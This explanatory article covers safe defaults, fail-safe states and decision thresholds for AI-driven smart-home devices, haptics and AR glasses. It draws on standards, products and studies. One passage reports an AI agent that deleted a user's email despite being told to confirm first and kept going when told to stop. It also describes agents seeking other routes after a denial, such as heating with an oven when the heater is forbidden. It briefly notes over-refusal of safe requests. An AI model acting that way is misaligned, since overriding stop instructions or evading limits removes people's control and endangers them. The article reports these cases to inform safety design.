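# Safe defaults and physical safety constraints for ambient AI, haptic devices and augmented reality

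## What ambient, haptic and augmented-reality AI can do to a person

Ambient artificial intelligence (AI) continuously senses a space or a wearer and acts through nearby devices, often without a typed request. A haptic device uses force, vibration, heat or electric current to stimulate the sense of touch or move the body. Augmented reality (AR) adds virtual images or sounds to what the user sees and hears of the real surroundings. Engineers long ran these systems with ordinary programs, but many newer ones rely on a large language model, an AI model that writes text in response to text and, in many versions, camera images. When that text sets an oven's temperature or the current through an electrode, or tells someone on a ladder what to do next, an error can injure a person.

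### What the model decides

Gemini for Home, a current ambient product, is the voice assistant that is replacing Google Assistant on Google's speakers and displays. In the release notes for Google Home, Google (2026) lists "Preheat the smart oven to 350°" among the commands added on 31 March 2026. The model determines which device the user means, what it should do and at what setting. Since 27 May it can also act when nobody is speaking. The owner describes an event in ordinary words, such as children walking up to the door or a car door left open, and the model uses the camera picture to determine whether the event has happened and whether other devices should respond. The Google Home app can also turn a typed description into an automation, a rule that runs by itself. According to Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features*, the user can change the draft before saving it.

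Generated muscle stimulation is a haptic research prototype in which an AI model determines which of the wearer's muscles should contract, and electrodes on the skin deliver the current to make them contract.

SPECS, augmented-reality glasses from Snap, began shipping on 3 December 2026. GeekRadar's *Snap SPECS start shipping. Continuous AR lasts about an hour* (2026) lists four infrared cameras that track the hands, another that maps the surrounding space, and a see-through display with a 51-degree field of view. The glasses can show maps, notifications, games and AI help, according to Michigan Public's *Are Snap's $2,195 smart glasses the next big thing in tech?* (2026). Snap's *Introducing SPECS Augmented Reality Glasses* (2026) promises AI that works from what the wearer sees and places guidance where it is needed. The model therefore identifies what the wearer is looking at and selects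 what to tell them about it, while the wearer makes all the physical movements.

### Three routes to injury

A device can change a person's surroundings through heat, locks or motion. Google's *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* includes commands to lock every door and to set the room to 72°F (about 22°C). A locked door can delay someone trying to leave a burning house, a thermostat can let a baby's room get too cold, and a robot vacuum can trip a person on the stairs. These injuries may happen hours after the command, in another room, to someone who never heard it. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research lab for the safety of AI that acts on the physical world, argue that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact. They give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler, where the injury comes from what the child does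 next and not from the robot hitting anyone.

A device can also put energy straight into the body, as force, heat or current. Any injury follows the command directly and immediately, so a person has little chance to step in. The harm depends on the amount of force, the temperature, the current and how long the exposure lasts. This makes it the easiest route to harm to describe with numerical limits, although a limit that suits a healthy adult may be wrong for a child or for someone with little feeling in the skin.

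Finally, a device can cause harm through the user's own actions, by blocking their view, distracting them or giving them wrong information. Snap compares the SPECS picture to a 115-inch cinema screen about 10 feet (3 metres) away, and also suggests using the glasses for walking directions in a city. A large virtual object can hide a real one, and a notification can take the wearer's eyes off the road at the kerb. A loudspeaker with no display can still give bad first-aid advice, and a Dutch test of AI glasses looked at advice of this kind. In each case the device exerts no force on anyone. Alt and colleagues leave such systems out of their definition of physical AI, which covers machines with at least one actuator (a part that moves or otherwise acts on the world) and excludes AI that acts through a human intermediary. This exclusion makes sense for research on robots, but applying it to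 bodily injury would leave out a person who steps into traffic while following a navigation arrow.

### One request, from sensing to stopping

A request passes through much the same chain whatever its route. Alt and colleagues describe four layers in physical AI: perceiving the surroundings, understanding the situation and the task, planning, and turning the plan into action. A fault in any layer can disrupt all the layers after it. A household appliance also needs a step for stopping, because an oven keeps heating until something turns it off. The oven command from Google's release notes serves as the example throughout.

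**Sensing.** A microphone picks up speech and software turns it into text, which may include words that nobody meant for the assistant. Gemini for Home's optional Continued Conversation mode keeps the microphone open for a few seconds after each answer. A cook who reads a recipe aloud in those seconds may speak the exact words of an oven command. In April 2026, Google reported that Gemini for Home had become better at separating commands from "background household chatter".

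**Interpretation.** The model must work out the room, device, operation and value, though people leave much of this unsaid. *PEC-Home* (2026) sorts household commands into four levels by how many of these parts the speaker omits. In the most complete commands, the speaker asks for the bedroom air conditioner to be set to 26 degrees at 10 p.m. A less complete command names the device and asks the assistant to take care of it tonight. The model guesses the missing parts, and its guess can affect more devices than the speaker intended. In March 2026 Google had to narrow the command "turn off the kitchen" so that it affected only the lights. In the oven command, the missing part is the unit. A cake bakes normally at 350 °F (about 177 °C), but 350 °C is hotter than most domestic ovens go.

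**Decision.** The model chooses an action and writes it in a form the device accepts. *Trail* (2026) tested three small Qwen2.5 models on this task, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The test home had four devices: a bulb and a thermostat in the living room, a bulb on the balcony and a lock on the front door. The largest model issued a command to switch on a bedroom air conditioner, which the home did not have. The smallest copied an impossible brightness of 150 from the user's request into its command for the balcony light. These are old models, small enough to run inside the home, so their mistakes are little evidence of how often a leading model of late 2026 would make errors. They do show what happens when no component checks the value before the command is sent.

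The command travels over a network to the oven. Google attributes many "offline" messages and slow responses to hidden connection errors, and some to an expired link between two companies' accounts. Losing a command to heat the oven delays dinner, but losing a command to switch it off leaves it hot, possibly after the cook has gone out.

An assistant also has to interpret the word "stop". If music is playing, a timer is running and the oven is on, "stop" could refer to any of them, or to the assistant's own talking. Google didn't let users silence an answer without also stopping the music until May 2026. In late November, Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*, reported that Google had also fixed a bug in stopping media playback. Even if the assistant understands that "stop" means the oven, it can only cut the power, and the metal takes a long time to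 cool.

Google publishes a list of fixes for faults in its products, most of them involving lights, music and alarms. The list is good evidence of where failures occur, but it doesn't include failure rates, and the Google faults it describes cause annoyance rather than injury.

### The basic safety vocabulary

Safety engineers use a handful of terms for such situations. The same oven can illustrate all of them.

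| Term | Meaning | The oven |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to injury | The oven door is hot and a two-year-old is in the kitchen |
| Harm | The injury itself | A burned hand |
| Risk | The severity of a harm combined with its probability | How bad the burn would be, together with how likely it is |
| Safe default | What the system does when no one has chosen otherwise, or when it lacks the information to choose | The oven stays off until an adult confirms the request |
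| Safe state | The condition the system moves to after a fault or a stop, because it does least harm there | Heating element off, door shut |
| Safety constraint | A stated limit that the system's behaviour must satisfy | Never hotter than 250 °C |
| Hard constraint | A safety constraint enforced by code or hardware that the AI model cannot change | A switch that cuts the power above 250 °C, whatever the command |

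Whether an object is hazardous depends on its surroundings as well as its own state. A hot oven door can burn someone in the kitchen, but it endangers nobody when no one is home. An assistant that receives only the oven's temperature cannot distinguish these cases. Researchers have used hospital injury records as a source of realistic cases for testing AI models.

An error that is rare in one home can happen many times a day across a million homes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant turns on the oven by mistake once in 10,000 commands. A household that gives 20 commands a day would see this about once in 16 months, and might assume someone misspoke. A million such households would see 2,000 cases a day. If a small child is within reach of the oven in one case out of a hundred, 20 children a day would be at risk of burns.

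Some shipped products already have cautious defaults. TechRadar's *Google Gemini is your new smart home butler* describes how Gemini can open the Google Home app when a request concerns cameras or locks. TechRadar presents this as protection for the user's data, but opening the app also gives a person the chance to look before a door unlocks.

A constraint may cover several devices at once, as in the rule in *From Ideal to Real* (2026) that the air conditioner and the heater must never be on together. Whether a constraint is hard depends on where it is implemented. An instruction to keep the television at a sensible volume is only part of the model's input, and the model may not follow it. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) instead proposes a built-in safeguard. If the model mistakenly outputs a volume of 100, the safeguard lowers it to a safe threshold,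 such as 50, without user intervention.

### Fixed and generated actions

Home Assistant, a home automation platform, offers both older and newer kinds of control. Its own assistant, Assist, accepts a predetermined list of mostly home-control commands, while a connected language model takes open-ended requests, according to Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025). A tester can try every listed command on every device and record the result. The program may still do something unsafe, such as starting a heater with laundry draped over it, but it will do the same thing each time, and one correction removes the fault.

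A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Most products pick partly at random, so the same request can produce different commands at different times. A fixed program computes an action *a* = *f*(*c*), where *c* comes from a finite list of commands. A language model instead draws *a* from a probability distribution *p*(*a* | *x*), where *x* is everything in its input, and no one can list every possible *x*.

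Even without randomness, there would be no fixed list of what each request does, because the request is only part of the model's input. The prompt in *From Ideal to Real* includes the time of day, the sensor readings and the state of the home, along with a question about how the model would set each device to make the room comfortable. A change in any of these can change the answer. The model itself can also change. In May 2026, Google moved Gemini for Home to a new model, Gemini 3.1, across all the homes in the programme.

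Testing therefore yields an estimate where it used to yield certainty. If a request fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5 percent when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after 1,000 clean trials the failure rate could still be 3 in 1,000. To rule out the one-in-10,000 oven error with the same confidence, a tester needs about 30,000 clean trials, and the result covers only one wording of the request in one kitchen.

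Often a request has no single right answer to test against. *AdaHome* (2026) notes that "the living room is dusty" suggests starting the robot vacuum, though turning on an air purifier is also reasonable, and that a "morning routine" involves different devices for different people. The evaluation therefore used a second language model to judge whether each result was appropriate, alongside human ratings.

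The oven itself accepts only a few commands, however freely the model writes. Hewitt, in a thesis on smart home assistants that run locally, adds a deterministic mechanism (one that always treats the same input in the same way) to validate the model's commands. A check of that kind could reject both the missing air conditioner and the brightness of 150, but it cannot establish whether a permitted command is the right one. *LocalIntent* (2026) notes that a valid structure does not guarantee a correct outcome, and heating an oven to 350 °F is valid whether or not a child is leaning on the door. Alt and colleagues call safe behaviour for a robot in a kitchen with a child in it an open problem, because there are too many possible situations to specify in advance. That difficulty is also some reason to use a model, since one with a camera might take account of the child, which a fixed timer cannot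 do.

### People who chose none of the settings

A home assistant can reach people who did not set it up, such as children and visitors. When one person switches a home to Gemini for Home, everyone there can use it immediately, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. The switch also applies to compatible devices added later, and the home cannot go back to Google Assistant. Once Continued Conversation is turned on, it works for guests too.

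Google does set some defaults for these people. The assistant filters its answers for guests unless someone changes the setting, and always filters them for children whose voices it has learned to recognise. An adult can also pause access or schedule quiet periods. But the filter applies only to spoken answers on sensitive topics, so it does not stop a toddler who never speaks to the assistant from touching a hot oven door.

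Outside the home, bystanders have even less say. Snap's SPECS have a light that comes on during recording, so a passer-by can see that the camera is recording but not that an approaching cyclist is reading a map on the glasses. Electrical stimulation may move a person's arm while they are holding a knife beside someone else. Bystanders can't change the device's settings, so any protection they get has to be in place by default.

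## Choosing what the system does when it is unsure

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper on computer security, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommended "fail-safe defaults", under which a program may open a file only if someone has given it permission. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that the designers of a large system will always overlook something. If access requires permission, an overlooked file stays shut, and a user who needs it soon complains. If the system instead allows everything except what is on a list of prohibitions, the file stays open and normal use doesn't reveal the mistake.

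### Permission to start and permission to stop

The same reasoning applies to any command that starts a physical action. If an assistant may operate only the devices on an approved list, it will fail to switch on a newly bought heater, and the owner will notice the same day. With a list of forbidden dangerous devices instead, the assistant can switch on the new heater while a curtain is touching it, and the household may not realize the heater was missing from the list until they see smoke.

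Matter, a shared command language for smart-home devices from different makers, applies the principle to cooktops. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Device Library Specification R1.4.2* (2025) requires a cooktop to accept a remote "off" and forbids a remote "on". The remote "off" is for people who leave home with the cooktop on. The definition in matter.js, a software library for the standard, also rules out "toggle", a command that switches a device to its opposite state and would turn on a burner that was off. Ovens have no such blanket ban, though makers may restrict remote control where regional rules require it.

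This one-way switch works because a cold cooktop hurts nobody. Leaving a file unopened is similarly safe, since the file stays as it was. But in other cases, switching off or refusing to act can itself cause injury. A person supported by a motor may fall when it stops, and a house in January gets colder while the software waits.

### When "off" injures someone

Builders call an electric lock "fail-safe" if it unlocks when the power fails and "fail-secure" if it stays locked. A fail-safe default keeps a file closed but opens an escape route. The City of Austin requires designers to state what the lock on each electrically locked exit will do when the power fails, the alarm sounds or the sprinklers run. The Minnesota State Fire Marshal's *Sensor release of electrically locked egress doors* covers doors that unlock when a sensor detects someone approaching from inside, and requires them to unlock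 in all three events. A button within 5 feet (1.5 metres) of the door must also cut the lock's power directly, so that people can get out even if the computer has crashed.

The power-loss rule also appears in the 2024 US model codes, according to iDigHardware's *Decoded fire protection system requirements for special locking arrangements* (2026). But unlocking doors can be dangerous, and the codes account for some of the dangers. iDigHardware (2023) describes exits that may delay a person for 15 or 30 seconds, except during a fire alarm or power failure. Health-care units may keep doors locked until an evacuation if patients would be at risk outside.

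Electric car doors have raised the same problem. *ODI Resume* (2026), from the US vehicle-safety regulator NHTSA, concerns the 2022 Tesla Model 3, which has a mechanical release for the front doors but not the back. NHTSA found one complaint about a concealed release among about 179,000 cars. In July 2026 it declined to open a defect investigation but agreed to begin work on a possible new rule. Scientific American's *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* cites a Bloomberg count of at least 15 people who died in crashes where Tesla doors could not open. The count does not show how many a better release would have saved.

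China will require mechanical releases on car doors from 1 January 2027, and models already approved will have two more years to comply (Associated Press, 2026). Global China EV's *Draft regulation in China would force EVs to add mechanical door handles* cites Chinese crash data in which 67 percent of electronic handles opened the door after a side collision, compared with 98 percent of mechanical ones. Differences between the cars or the crashes could explain part of that gap.

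An exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps people with weak or paralysed legs to walk, can let its wearer fall if the power fails. Patients have little ability to recover their balance, according to *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lists "device stoppage" as a malfunction that puts wearers at risk, according to *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications*. Manufacturers have chosen different safe states. In a power failure, the Ekso locks its knees and leaves the hips free so that the wearer stays standing, according to Innolitics' summary of its FDA file. The Indego, which people also use at home, does the same. The ReWalk gradually lowers the wearer. Locking the knees prevents a fall but can leave the wearer stuck standing, while lowering the wearer requires clear floor or a chair.

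Some headsets have an opaque screen and show the room through cameras. If the picture goes black on a staircase, the wearer cannot see the next step. When the software fails, it is better to remove the virtual objects and keep showing the plain camera picture, sent by a path that does not depend on the AI model. If the camera fails, the headset can use sound to alert the wearer to stand still and lift the headset. The problem is easier with see-through glasses such as Snap's SPECS, because the wearer can still see the street when the display is off.

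The safe state for heating is between off and full power. If a thermostat loses its connection in freezing weather, turning the heating off can burst the pipes and chill a baby, while running it at full power can overheat the baby. The heating system could hold a moderate temperature, say 18 °C, without the network. An empty house needs only enough heat to protect the pipes, but a system that cannot tell whether anyone is home should assume that someone is.

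### How likely the danger must be

Once designers have picked a safe state, they must decide how much evidence of danger should send the system there. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *B* the harm that intervening prevents if it is real, and *C* the harm that intervening causes if it is not. On average, intervening prevents *pB* and causes (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile when

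*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and so the system should act when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Pauker and Kassirer brought this reasoning to medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), using it to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy person. The two formulas are identical when *H* replaces *C*.

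In the stove example, a spoiled dinner counts as 1 unit of harm and a kitchen fire as 99. These figures, like the others in the table, are invented.

| Decision | *B* | *C* | Act when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a stove that may start a fire | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Unlock a door that people inside cannot open by hand | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Unlock a door that people inside can open by hand | 10 | 10 | 50% |

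The stove's threshold is low because stopping it needlessly only ruins a meal. Unlocking a door needlessly can let a burglar in or a toddler out, so the system needs stronger evidence to do it. If the people inside can turn a handle to get out, unlocking mainly helps rescuers, so *B* is smaller and the threshold is higher. Better hardware can lower the threshold. A lock that releases only from the inside keeps burglars out, and if that cut *C* from 10 to 1, the threshold in the second row would fall to about 1 percent. Fire codes that require a door to unlock on any alarm, real or false, in effect set *B* far above *C*.

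The probability and the harm have to refer to the same event. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the harm. In the stove example, *p* is the chance of a fire, but a sensor may only estimate the chance that the cook has left. If one unattended stove in 50 would start a fire, and attended stoves never do, a 1 percent chance of fire corresponds to a 50 percent chance that the cook has left. If a designer applied the 1 percent threshold to the cook's absence instead, the system would often turn off the stove while someone was cooking.

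A system can also ask the user. In Pauker and Kassirer's method, a doctor should order a test before deciding when the probability of disease falls between two thresholds. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, used the same structure for LookOut, a Microsoft research program that offered to make calendar appointments from email. LookOut did nothing when the user probably didn't want help, acted when the user probably did, and asked in between. If the harm from asking is *a* and asking always brings a correct answer in time, it is the best choice when *p* lies between *a*/*B* and 1 − *a*/*C*. With *a* = 0.1, that range for the stove runs from 0.1 percent to 90 percent, so asking seems best for most values of *p*, provided that people read the question.

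### What each default costs

An assistant that stays idle until invoked never acts on a wrong guess about what people want, but it does nothing for a cook who has fallen asleep. As a compromise, LookOut's manual mode took no action unasked but could put a red check mark on its icon when it would have acted. Users who pointed at the icon saw what it would have done.

Asking the user before acting takes time and attention, and the designer still has to decide what the system does if nobody answers. LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then apologised and disappeared if nobody had answered. That suits a calendar, where doing nothing is harmless. With a stove, the lack of an answer is further evidence that nobody is there, so the system should turn the stove off. If an AI model asks before using electrical current to contract someone's muscles and gets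 no answer, it should not apply the current.

A device can also start with a weak force or gentle heat and increase it only if the person doesn't object. Horvitz similarly recommended that software do less, but do it correctly, when it is uncertain. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. Starting low delays the benefit and helps only when a smaller dose is safer. An exoskeleton at half strength may let the wearer's knees buckle, and someone with little feeling in the skin may not notice slow warming until it has burned them.

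Time limits turn off appliances that everyone has forgotten, but they also interrupt a stew that needs six hours, and each extension requires another prompt. A time limit that turns off the heating in winter creates a danger instead of preventing one.

If the motor is weak enough for the user to hold back, or a clutch slips under load, the user can stop a movement by resisting it, without having to find a button. This limits the useful force the device can provide, and it protects frail users least. A device that carries someone's weight also cannot give way so easily.

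It is hard to know when to apply stricter settings for children, because a camera can show that a child is in the kitchen but can seldom rule out one behind the counter. By the formula, strict settings are the better choice even when the probability of a child being present is low, if they only add a step for an adult using the oven. In a home without children, that step is a daily nuisance. The owners may remove it, and the safeguard will then be missing if a grandchild comes to stay.

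### Whether people read what they approve

Most of the recent evidence on prompts comes from software agents, AI systems that run commands, edit files and send messages for a user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through, one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. The lower rate later in a session is consistent with habituation, but testers who saw 50 prompts may have differed from the rest.

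The stove calculation changes a great deal if people rarely pay attention to the question. Suppose a person's answer averts a real danger only with probability *r*, and a missed or careless answer leaves the stove on. Asking is then best when the probability of danger is between *a*/(*rB*) and (*C* − *a*)/(*C* + (1 − *r*)*B*). If *r* is 13.6 percent, that range shrinks from 0.1–90 percent to roughly 0.7–1.0 percent, and above it the system should switch the stove off without asking. People may well pay more attention to a stove than to a line of code, so the figure is only an illustration. A prompt such as "The stove will turn off in one minute unless you press Keep cooking" can avoid much of the problem because it is safe to ignore, though a person could still press the button out of habit and leave a dangerous stove on.

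Prompting people less often does not guarantee that they answer more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model let routine actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

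The rule-writers saw an average of 10.9 prompts and stopped only about 40 percent of the overreach, while people who judged every action saw 18 prompts and stopped 60 percent. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when asked, they approved two-thirds of the excess actions. Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rule-writing group, which weakens the comparison. Even so, an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and the person may make it less carefully later.

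Poorly worded prompts contribute too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. But plain language is not enough by itself, since everyone in Yan's experiment saw plain descriptions.

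Automatic screening has the best results so far. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that its testers saw. Asking about larger decisions may also help. Users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of the plans they review but only 3 percent of individual permission requests, though a plan may contain more to object to. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, proposes that prompts show whether and how an action can be undone. This would suit a home well, because some actions there, such as turning on a light, are easy to reverse, while others can cause harm that cannot be undone, such as a burn.

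### When people switch the caution off

People may disable cautious defaults if they make a product too annoying. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts bypassed. If a cooktop shuts off during every long simmer, its owner may tape over the sensor and end up worse off than with a milder setting that stayed on.

Designers can include this harm in the threshold. Suppose each needless stop has a 5 percent chance of making a household disable the stove's protection, and losing that protection does 180 units of harm over the years. Each needless stop then adds 9 units of expected harm, which raises *C* from 1 to 10 and the threshold from 1 to about 9 percent. The objection is therefore right that designers who count only spoiled dinners intervene too often, but it does not justify waiting until a fire is more likely than not.

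Designers can also reserve interruptions for actions that could cause serious harm. Anthropic's check is designed to catch actions that are irreversible, destructive or outside the user's own environment, and it lets routine ones proceed. At home, turning on a lamp needs no confirmation, and a maximum oven temperature doesn't interrupt normal cooking. An override can expire automatically, so if a cook disables the sensor to make a stew tonight, it will be on again tomorrow.

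Safe defaults still have drawbacks. A wheelchair user who can't reach the knobs might benefit from starting a cooktop by voice, but Matter's off-only rule prevents it. AI models can also refuse safe requests, an error that researchers now measure alongside compliance with dangerous requests.

### Who may loosen a default

Saltzer and Schroeder describe two ways to control who may change a permission. Under "self control", each permission includes a list of who may change it. Under "hierarchical control", a second permission governs the first, a third governs the second, and so on. Physical devices need a hierarchy because the person asking for a looser setting is often not the person it could hurt.

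An adult can reasonably choose a stronger vibration on their own wrist, up to the manufacturer's limit, but should not be able to remove the oven's child settings with a spoken command that anyone in the kitchen could imitate. Anyone in the household, including guests, should be able to stop a device or make it more cautious, as long as stopping it leads to a safe state. Only an adult should be able to loosen a setting, and if the risk falls on another adult, that person should have to agree.

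Employers know the workplace and may have good reason to tighten a limit. But they also profit from faster work while the worker risks injury, so they should not be able to raise an exoskeleton's force or silence a headset's warnings without someone else's approval. App developers can't see the room or the user's body, so their software should only request actions within limits it cannot change. Horvitz let LookOut's users set their own thresholds for asking and acting, which was reasonable when the worst result was an unwanted appointment in their calendar.

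The AI model should be able to tighten a default but never to loosen one. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but nothing enforced her instruction, and the agent began deleting her email anyway and continued when she told it to stop. A refusal can also be too narrow. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies a request. A home assistant that is forbidden to switch on the heater could try to warm the kitchen with the oven, so the limit has to cover every device that could produce the same danger. Anthropic's automated check never approves certain actions, so a user who wants one must leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

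Manufacturers can change defaults too, through software updates. When Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new sessions in August 2026, it did not change the setting for users who had already chosen a different one. The maker of a device that can burn or move someone should keep the stricter of the old and new settings until the person at risk agrees to the change.

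## Assistants that control household devices

After a language model writes a command for a heater or an oven, a hub or the manufacturer's online service translates it into the appliance's format. A controller inside the appliance then powers the heating element or the motor, so the appliance is the last place to catch an error.

### Wrong device, wrong value, wrong time

Smart plugs make it easy for an assistant to turn on the wrong device. If someone connects a fan heater to a plug named "bedroom plug", the name doesn't show that the plug feeds a heater, when it might feed a lamp, and a request to turn on everything in the bedroom starts the heater. *Matter On/Off Plug-in Unit*, a post on the Home Assistant community forum, points out that Matter has no standard way to express what kind of load a switch can carry, so an AI controller has to infer it. Some appliance manuals forbid external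 timers and switches. Cutting and restoring the power can reset the thermal cut-out, the part that stops an appliance from overheating.

Wrong values often come from confusing units or conventions. The Connectivity Standards Alliance allows Matter ovens to receive a temperature only as a number in °C, not as a level such as "low", so software has to convert the temperature in an American recipe. An unconverted 350 would be out of range for most ovens, but a slow roast at 250 °F (121 °C) would become 250 °C, which many accept. Windows and blinds have a similar problem with direction. The prompt in *From Ideal to Real* uses 1 for a device that is on, but for windows 0 means open and 1 means closed. A model that confuses the two conventions will open a window when it should close it.

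A correct command can also come at the wrong time, because the assistant is rarely the only controller. A Matter robot vacuum may respond to its own buttons, a schedule, another app or an internal timeout. An assistant that resumes a paused vacuum may not know that a parent paused it because a baby was on the floor. Matter removes some of these risks for ovens by prohibiting pause and resume commands, as well as a preset mode for the oven to enter at start-up.

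### Hazards that no single command shows

Two automations can each be sensible but cause trouble together. For example, one might open a window when the room is humid, while another runs the heater when the room is cold. After a shower on a winter night, the heater could run for hours with the window open. The two rules control different devices and affect each other only through the air. *From Ideal to Real* describes an earlier analysis of 267 apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform, which sorted conflicts by whether the apps shared a device, a physical medium or a stored variable. A list of which app controls which device would reveal only the conflicts over a shared device.

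The timing of two rules can make them dangerous together. If one rule unlocks the doors when the smoke alarm sounds and another locks them at 11 p.m., then if the alarm sounds at 10:59, people have one minute before the doors lock again. The smoke rule needs priority for as long as the alarm lasts.

Messages can also arrive late or not at all. Google's *स्मार्ट होम कुकटॉप गाइड*, the Hindi edition of its guide for makers of connected cooktops, sets targets of at most 800 milliseconds for delay and at least 97 percent for reliability. A product could meet the reliability target and still fail on three requests in a hundred. If failures were independent, one retry would cut this to about nine in 10,000, but a dead router blocks both attempts. The assistant therefore has to confirm that the burner is off and alert someone if it cannot.

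A command to turn a device on can be worse if it arrives late than if it is lost. If a preheat command is delayed for an hour while the router restarts, the cook may have put a plastic tray in the oven by then. Commands that start heat should expire within seconds or minutes, but a late command to turn a device off is usually still useful. The 2020 edition of the general international standard for household appliances added requirements on the effects of transmission failures over public networks, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2023).

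Device readings go out of date, and some are placeholders. When a Matter washing machine is switched off and cannot supply its real values, the specification recommends that it report "Stopped" and "No Error", which an assistant cannot distinguish from measurements. A room air conditioner in the same condition returns an empty value for the temperature, which is safer because software can treat it as unknown. Presence detection is also often unreliable. If a system classifies a home as empty because the only phone has left, a rule that then turns off the heater can leave a grandparent who is still inside in the cold.

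### Searching for unsafe states with simulated residents

*From Ideal to Real* looked for such combinations by fuzzing, which means testing software with many varied inputs. It simulated one room with seven devices, using outdoor temperature and humidity recorded between 2018 and 2023. A language model playing the resident chose the device settings every 30 simulated minutes, and every minute a program checked ten rules written in temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time.

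Without the simulated resident, the home broke four of the ten rules, all about heating, ventilation or keeping the temperature and humidity in range. With the resident, violations of all ten rules became more common. The rules broken most often concerned the temperature range, the humidity range and closing the window when everyone is away. The home on its own did worst in cold months, while the simulated residents broke more rules in hot months, with another peak in January, so a test in only one season would have missed part of this pattern.

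The study attributes the increase to human unpredictability, but its evidence is weak. It used Vicuna and Llama 2, models several generations old, and did not compare their choices with those of real residents. One worked example given to the models mistakenly treats a 0 °C room as already being at 16 °C and leaves the air conditioning off for that reason. Some violations may therefore be model errors that no resident would make. The rates also count each minute separately, so a window left open for half an hour can add 30 violations.

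These flaws matter less to a designer looking for hazards. If a model can mistakenly leave the heater and the air conditioner running together, nothing in the home prevents it, and a guest or a child could do the same. The method can show which states need a safeguard, but not how often they occur.

### Recognising that something is wrong

An assistant could also watch the home for hazards that the rules missed. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,400 samples, half of them normal. Of the 4,400 samples, 2,000 were snapshots of 62 devices, in which a fault might be a heater and an air conditioner both running. The other 2,400 were logs of device changes, averaging about 400 entries, in which a fault appears only over time, such as a humidifier running while the humidity keeps falling. The team created the faults by editing normal samples, many of which GPT-5 had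 written.

They tested 13 models and reported full results for ten, three of which are in the table. "Faults found" is the share of abnormal samples the model flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of normal samples it flagged.

| Model | Snapshots: faults found | Snapshots: false alarms | Logs: faults found | Logs: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.9% | 5.5% | 48.8% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 29.7% | 79.8% | 59.2% |
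| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6% | 47.2% | 91.0% | 78.2% |

Zou and colleagues ranked the models by F1, which combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the logs with 67.6 percent, barely above the 66.7 percent that a program would score by flagging every sample in a test where half are abnormal. GPT-5 was much more useful on the snapshots, but an assistant with its false-alarm rate would still raise more than one false alarm a day if it checked the home every hour.

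Detecting a fault is also easier than locating it. Zou and colleagues scored each model's list of faulty devices by dividing the number it identified correctly by the number of devices on either its list or the correct list. If two devices are faulty and the model lists those two plus two working ones, it scores 0.5. The best average was 0.491 for snapshots and 0.365 for logs. In a smaller sample of 100 abnormal snapshots, GPT-5-mini judged 74 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's explanations acceptable. An assistant that detects a fault but misidentifies its source might switch off the heater when the thermostat is faulty.

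These are all 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. In a small test, adding worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 to 80.8 percent on snapshots and 71.2 percent on logs. Part of the difficulty may come from the data, since a log cannot show whether smoke comes from a burning pan or a frying steak.

### Acting while the hazard grows

In *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models can look for the cause of an alarm. A model controls a simulated house's networked sensors, cameras and a wheeled robot with two hands. In four of the 20 tasks, the same smoke alarm goes off because of an overheating pan, a pan already on fire, a resident cooking or a faulty sensor.

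The hazards keep developing while the model acts. The overheating pan catches fire 170 seconds after the alarm unless something turns off the stove first, and once it is on fire, turning off the burner doesn't put it out. Sending the robot to look uses up some of those 170 seconds.

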